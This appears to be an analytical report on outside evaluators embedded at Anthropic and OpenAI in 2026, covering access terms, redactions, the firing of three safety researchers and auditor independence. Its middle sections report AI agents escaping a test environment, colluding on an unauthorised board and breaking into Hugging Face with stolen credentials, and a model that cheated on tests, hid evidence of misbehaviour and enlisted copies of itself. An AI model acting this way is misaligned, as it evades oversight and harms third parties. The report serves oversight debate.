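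From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were escorted on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published in October, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. In that respect the terms were worse than those of the Frontier Risk Report, which allowed METR to tell readers about a redaction that mattered.

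METR's longest review that summer was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided data on training and compute, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as calling this "unprecedented access to internal data".

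The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow progress. The published version still included METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

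Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason has some support from the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut their precautions when they learn that a rival is close. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell from it which mattered more to the company.

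### Amodei's promise and Altman's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement on 12 September, while METR was still working there. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that a company has done so, and he did not call for a halt to training.

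His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
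3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that each side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, though Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose who would evaluate it. A legal requirement like the one he wanted would make the arrangement more like bank supervision and could raise it to level 4.

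Embedded evaluators matter for the second step because companies are unlikely to keep an agreement to slow down if they can't see whether their rivals are keeping it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying voluntary standard-setting would go better with permanent evaluators.

Amodei's promise was somewhat ambiguous from the start. He wrote of "ongoing" access in his essay but "permanent, employee-level access" in the post announcing it. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, used the stronger word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same". According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which agrees with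 the essay but does not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

Recruitment is one reason a rival might match such a promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, employees can impose the kind of penalty that made acceptance worthwhile in the two-firm example. But there is no evidence that this was Altman's motive, and he also had to answer for an attack by his own company's agents.

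### What Anthropic agreed

The negotiations were harder than Amodei's essay had suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR proposed terms for the whole industry: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, 33 days after the essay. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open.

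Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that a model won't do what its developers intend). Informal conversation matters because an evaluator who can only read documents has to know which ones to ask for.

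METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

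- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
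- In the third, METR has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

Anthropic announced in September that it was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The arrangement would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The company was also in talks with Hugging Face.

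The heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed came out three weeks after this agreement, but McCandlish said that the work was separate from the embedded evaluators. It had begun earlier, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It is hard to say whether the narrower categories agreed in October would have allowed the same redactions. An explanation of why research has sped up is neither customer data nor legal advice, and only some of it would count as model architecture. METR's first report under the new agreement should therefore be a better test of Anthropic's openness than the November report.

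### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims they will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased, along with training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. It can withhold information if sharing it is not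 technically feasible, or to protect security or intellectual property.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules about conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI has approved her as a contact, they can discuss it. If she isn't approved and approached Apollo herself, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently,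 for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but employees are unlikely to report something embarrassing if Apollo must involve OpenAI first.

METR's planned work at OpenAI has two parts. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR may set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, which includes checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The second part is another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, on which the two organisations had reached only a preliminary agreement.

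Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will analyse models during training to find and correct faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

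Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This should discourage unreasonable refusals, and it lets readers see what evidence is missing, which they could not do under METR's silent exit option.

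Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model that engineers used every day, the public would not find out. OpenAI accepted more openness in the spring, when METR published conclusions about agents inside the four participating companies. However, Transluce will give its full findings, including those it can't publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Because the public may not see some of these findings, it matters a good deal whether the committee acts on them.

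### The agreements compared

The first table shows what each evaluator may see, and the second what it may publish. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Agreement | Duration | Systems open to view | Who picks the staff | Whom evaluators may talk to | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Ongoing, from October | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | — | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR takes no payment |
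| Anthropic and SecureBio | — | One chapter of a risk report | — | — | — |
| Anthropic and Faculty (Accenture) | — | More limited than METR's | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | — | Approved staff; others once OpenAI is involved | — |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | — | — | METR takes no payment |
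| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | No fee; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Model internals during training | — | — | — |

| Agreement | Publication and redaction | Internal-only models | Appeals | Level |
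|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No approval needed; narrow redactions | — | METR may dispute redactions in public | 3 |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic must approve | — | — | 2 |
| Anthropic and Faculty (Accenture) | More limited than METR's | — | — | 1 or 2 |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report covers internal deployment | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions | 2 |
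| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI may redact confidential information | — | — | 2 (provisional) |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce edits its report; OpenAI may ask for redactions | No publication | OpenAI executives, then the board committee, or the committee directly | 2 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | — | — |

METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units they measure model use in. Payment and other forms of dependence can bias an evaluator even when the written terms are good.

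Only Anthropic's agreement with METR reaches level 3. Anthropic has given up its veto over the findings, and its announced limits on access are fixed categories. The agreement falls short of level 4 because a chief executive's promise of permanent access does not bind the company.

The publication terms in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would be enough for level 3, but OpenAI keeps a veto over access because it chooses which employees Apollo may question and can withhold material on broad grounds. Transluce's agreement is at level 2 for both access and publication, because OpenAI decides on requests for access and no result about an internal-only model may be published. METR's rating at OpenAI is provisional because some of the terms were not final. Goodfire's work has no rating because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models and is hardly an audit.

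Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's team at Anthropic each have six people, so the two arrangements differ mostly in what the evaluators are allowed to do once they are inside the companies.

### The argument over "employee-like" access

Many safety researchers responded that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the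 Hugging Face attack, so he knew more than most critics about how such visits work, but he may also have had a grievance over his dismissal.

Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access goes beyond what outsiders have generally had but is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce has little reason to understate the access it negotiated. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

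OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry has no binding standard, but evaluators had already published proposals. In October, METR proposed that evaluators get access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic had no established standard to follow either, yet it agreed to wider access a month before OpenAI. OpenAI's request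 for time is more convincing. It has let in four organisations with different expertise, some of which have never worked inside a developer on this scale, and companies worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival. A short pilot with narrow access is a sensible way to find out whether that worry is justified, as long as a wider pilot follows.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Korbak's reading will be hard to dispute if the terms stay as they are, but the pilot's narrow terms will look like caution if the new assessment lets Transluce publish results about internal-only models and choose whom it interviews.

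### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the other three dominant developers, have made less specific promises than Anthropic and OpenAI. All five joined the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to independent evaluations. That commitment alone puts the three at level 1. It is unclear whether any of them has since agreed to embedded evaluators, and on what terms.

Google and Meta have gone further than that at least once, when they opened their internal models to METR for the Frontier Risk Report. SpaceXAI has given METR access and tokens, which is closer to the model testing of 2025 than to an examination of the company. METR tentatively planned to repeat the industry-wide exercise in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the evaluator and to the public. If it also stops letting companies withdraw silently, readers will be able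 to see which companies joined and which left.

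## What happens when an outside review is unfavourable?

A contract defines what an evaluator may publish, but only a disagreement with the evaluator shows how far a developer accepts the check. METR's 2026 reviews are the best evidence on this, because METR publicly criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI while describing its dealings with them.

### An accepted conclusion and a rejected argument

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so it could check the argument.

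METR published its review on 8 May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model very weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out models that greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

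METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field, and METR's own tests suggested that it couldn't. None of this evidence existed when Anthropic released the model.

METR had also relied on hindsight in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its main objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave better during them. The tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

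In both cases Anthropic prepared changes to its text. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. Otherwise a company could correct its report just before the review came out and make fair criticism look mistaken. Even after the revision, METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion about R&D inadequately supported. Anthropic changed only its text, and because the model was already on sale, a stricter verdict could at most have led Anthropic to withdraw the model.

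### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development. The company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could also have requested an outside review. It had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

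METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers doubted the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

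The review of the R&D section went much deeper, because METR carried it out during its 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the Risk Report's cut-off date, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold.

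The cautious wording reflects uncertainty in the measurements. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold corresponds to scores rising twice as fast as before, which is well inside that interval, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The estimate also runs to October, three months after the models under review. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, was less cautious. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the findings and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

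METR also had weaker evidence from informal Slack polls and interviews, in which Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence in February, but this time the test scores pointed in the same direction. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

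Readers can't check that last figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In May, readers could weigh METR's objections against Anthropic's published argument, but in November they had to trust METR's judgement for much of the support for its conclusions.

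Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat quotes him promising another report within weeks on Anthropic's position under its own policy and on new safety and security steps. His statement did not mention delaying a model. Anthropic had finished training two more models since the one it completed in July. A warning threshold is much less useful if the company and its reviewer are still arguing about one model after the company has trained two newer ones.

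### A verdict OpenAI could have blocked

OpenAI asked METR to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without some of the usual restrictions, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's internal findings.

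METR concluded that the model was below both levels, but its main measurement failed. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating:

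| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

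OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and hid the evidence, sometimes trying to get another copy of itself to help. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports open misbehaviour would probably also notice worse tendencies. It warned that a later model with fewer recorded incidents might have learned to avoid detection, which a test before release could not rule out.

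OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. It also says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI did let METR publish the embarrassing result about cheating, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but METR had not concluded that the release was dangerous.

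### Six days at OpenAI

About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed for a task, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, but the breach began in testing. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, which cited The New York Times.

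OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times. Tomek Korbak, who became METR's technical contact, argued that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry. To help analyse the logs, METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had publicly called for an investigation.

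METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test would score them.

The team behind these findings had six days on site and used AI agents to read much of the material. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The counts are probably more reliable than the account of the motive, because a researcher can check a count against the logs, while explaining why hundreds of agents acted together takes much more interpretation.

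The investigation was limited, but it had wider effects than any of METR's longer reviews. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned days after the report appeared and warned publicly that some researchers thought their products could wipe out humanity. Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge to admit embedded evaluators followed within weeks. OpenAI also chose to pause some training, which METR could not have ordered.

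METR and Redwood Research found "a number of novel vulnerabilities" when they stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts. In March, a METR employee had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, so OpenAI was not the only developer with weak monitoring. In late October, according to Constantin, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors and they had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but engineers can design monitors to catch an attack they already know about, and the next attack may look quite different.

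### What the published cases leave out

The table compares what the developers changed after each review.

| Review, 2026 | Could the developer block it or redact it? | Known change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February R&D section (May) | — | Planned revisions to the text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Could block conclusions based on non-public information | None |
| Hugging Face breach (August) | — | New monitoring, further outside tests and a temporary halt to some training |
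| Anthropic's August misalignment section (October) | Could veto the whole review | None |
| Anthropic's August R&D section (November) | Could redact non-public information | Promise of a further report and stronger safeguards |

These cases show that both companies sometimes allow criticism they could have stopped, but not how often, because outsiders can't count the reviews a company blocked. Suppose evaluators wrote ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and companies blocked two of those four. The public would see two unfavourable reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true figure was 40%. METR's list has eight entries for reviews and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems between March and November 2026, none of them for a blocked review. There may have been no blocked reviews, or METR may not have been free to mention them.

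No published review in this group told a developer that a valuable model was too dangerous to release, which would be the hardest case. METR agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports that the risk was low or very low, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's critical level. A company that tolerates criticism of its survey methods might react differently to a finding that would stop a launch.

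A developer that receives an unfavourable review would still be free to launch the model. None of the terms announced for evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI gives them the power to stop a release. Apollo Research, for example, has no announced right to delay a model while OpenAI responds to its findings. An unfavourable finding has an effect only if other people, such as executives, board members, customers or officials, act on it. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to help them find the evidence.

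### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pushed for outside scrutiny or slower development, and Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing this on, Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, and the investigators asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

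Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier and opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation.

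OpenAI says it dismissed the employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

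The two accounts partly overlap. OpenAI itself says that unapproved messages to an outside safety researcher were part of the case against at least some of the three researchers. The dispute is over whether those messages contained secrets, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people with less inconvenient opinions for the same conduct. The company had a real leak to investigate, about model designs that it guards closely. It had also tolerated open dissent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be legal and ethical reasons for this, but outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without knowing what the information was.

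Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is hardly neutral, but an engineer who doesn't know exactly which rule her colleagues broke has good reason to avoid evaluators. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

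Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its evaluators in November. The rules for Apollo's interviews make it clearer whom employees may talk to, largely by requiring OpenAI's approval or involvement.

In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November and noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

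### Which disclosures the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That description could fit all three researchers. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

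The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". For the second ground, the act requires a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A worry that new model designs will gradually make AI harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

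The act's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. The act may protect an OpenAI engineer who tells her manager that a safety monitor has a dangerous fault, but probably not if she tells only a METR researcher. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member as well as with Greenblatt, so those conversations could differ in legal status.

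In a lawsuit under the act, the employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Records of repeated policy breaches would help OpenAI meet that standard, but the lack of a written explanation at the time could make that harder.

A developer can fill part of the gap by giving permission, as Anthropic has done for conversations with METR's embedded team. But permission protects an employee only while the company agrees about what it permitted, and Balesni's dispute with OpenAI is partly over this question. Written rules would help, as would a law adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to.

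## Can an evaluator stay independent of the company it examines?

Evaluators would still have reasons to go easy on a company even if employees who talk to them were protected. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and they examine some of the richest companies in the world. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power and a lack of uniform rules. An evaluator may depend on a developer for money, access, future work or permission to publish, and any of these dependencies can change its findings even if everyone involved is honest.

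### How honest people produce a lenient finding

A developer that pays for an evaluation can bias the result by choosing who does it, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest evaluators use different methods on the same model and estimate the chance of a serious failure at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the developer knows from past reports which evaluators tend to be lenient, it can hire the one who would estimate 1%. The public then sees only that estimate, although the average of the five is 3%.

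An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the company to grant it access again, so it might accept a vague answer instead of pressing for the logs. Access also limits which questions an evaluator can ask, and Fathom AI argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it ends up shaping the evaluator's entire method. The kind of access matters more than the amount. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

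Closeness to those people can also weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators may hope for a contract or a job at the company, or simply come to like its staff. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is a problem for embedded evaluation because the informal conversations that make it useful also create the friendships.

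Finally, an evaluator that needs permission to publish may soften a sentence to avoid weeks of argument. Such arguments are likely because what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk, as a person who knows about past dealings told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If the evaluator has already left out whatever it expected the company to redact, the company may never ask for a redaction.

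### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

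Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

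The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
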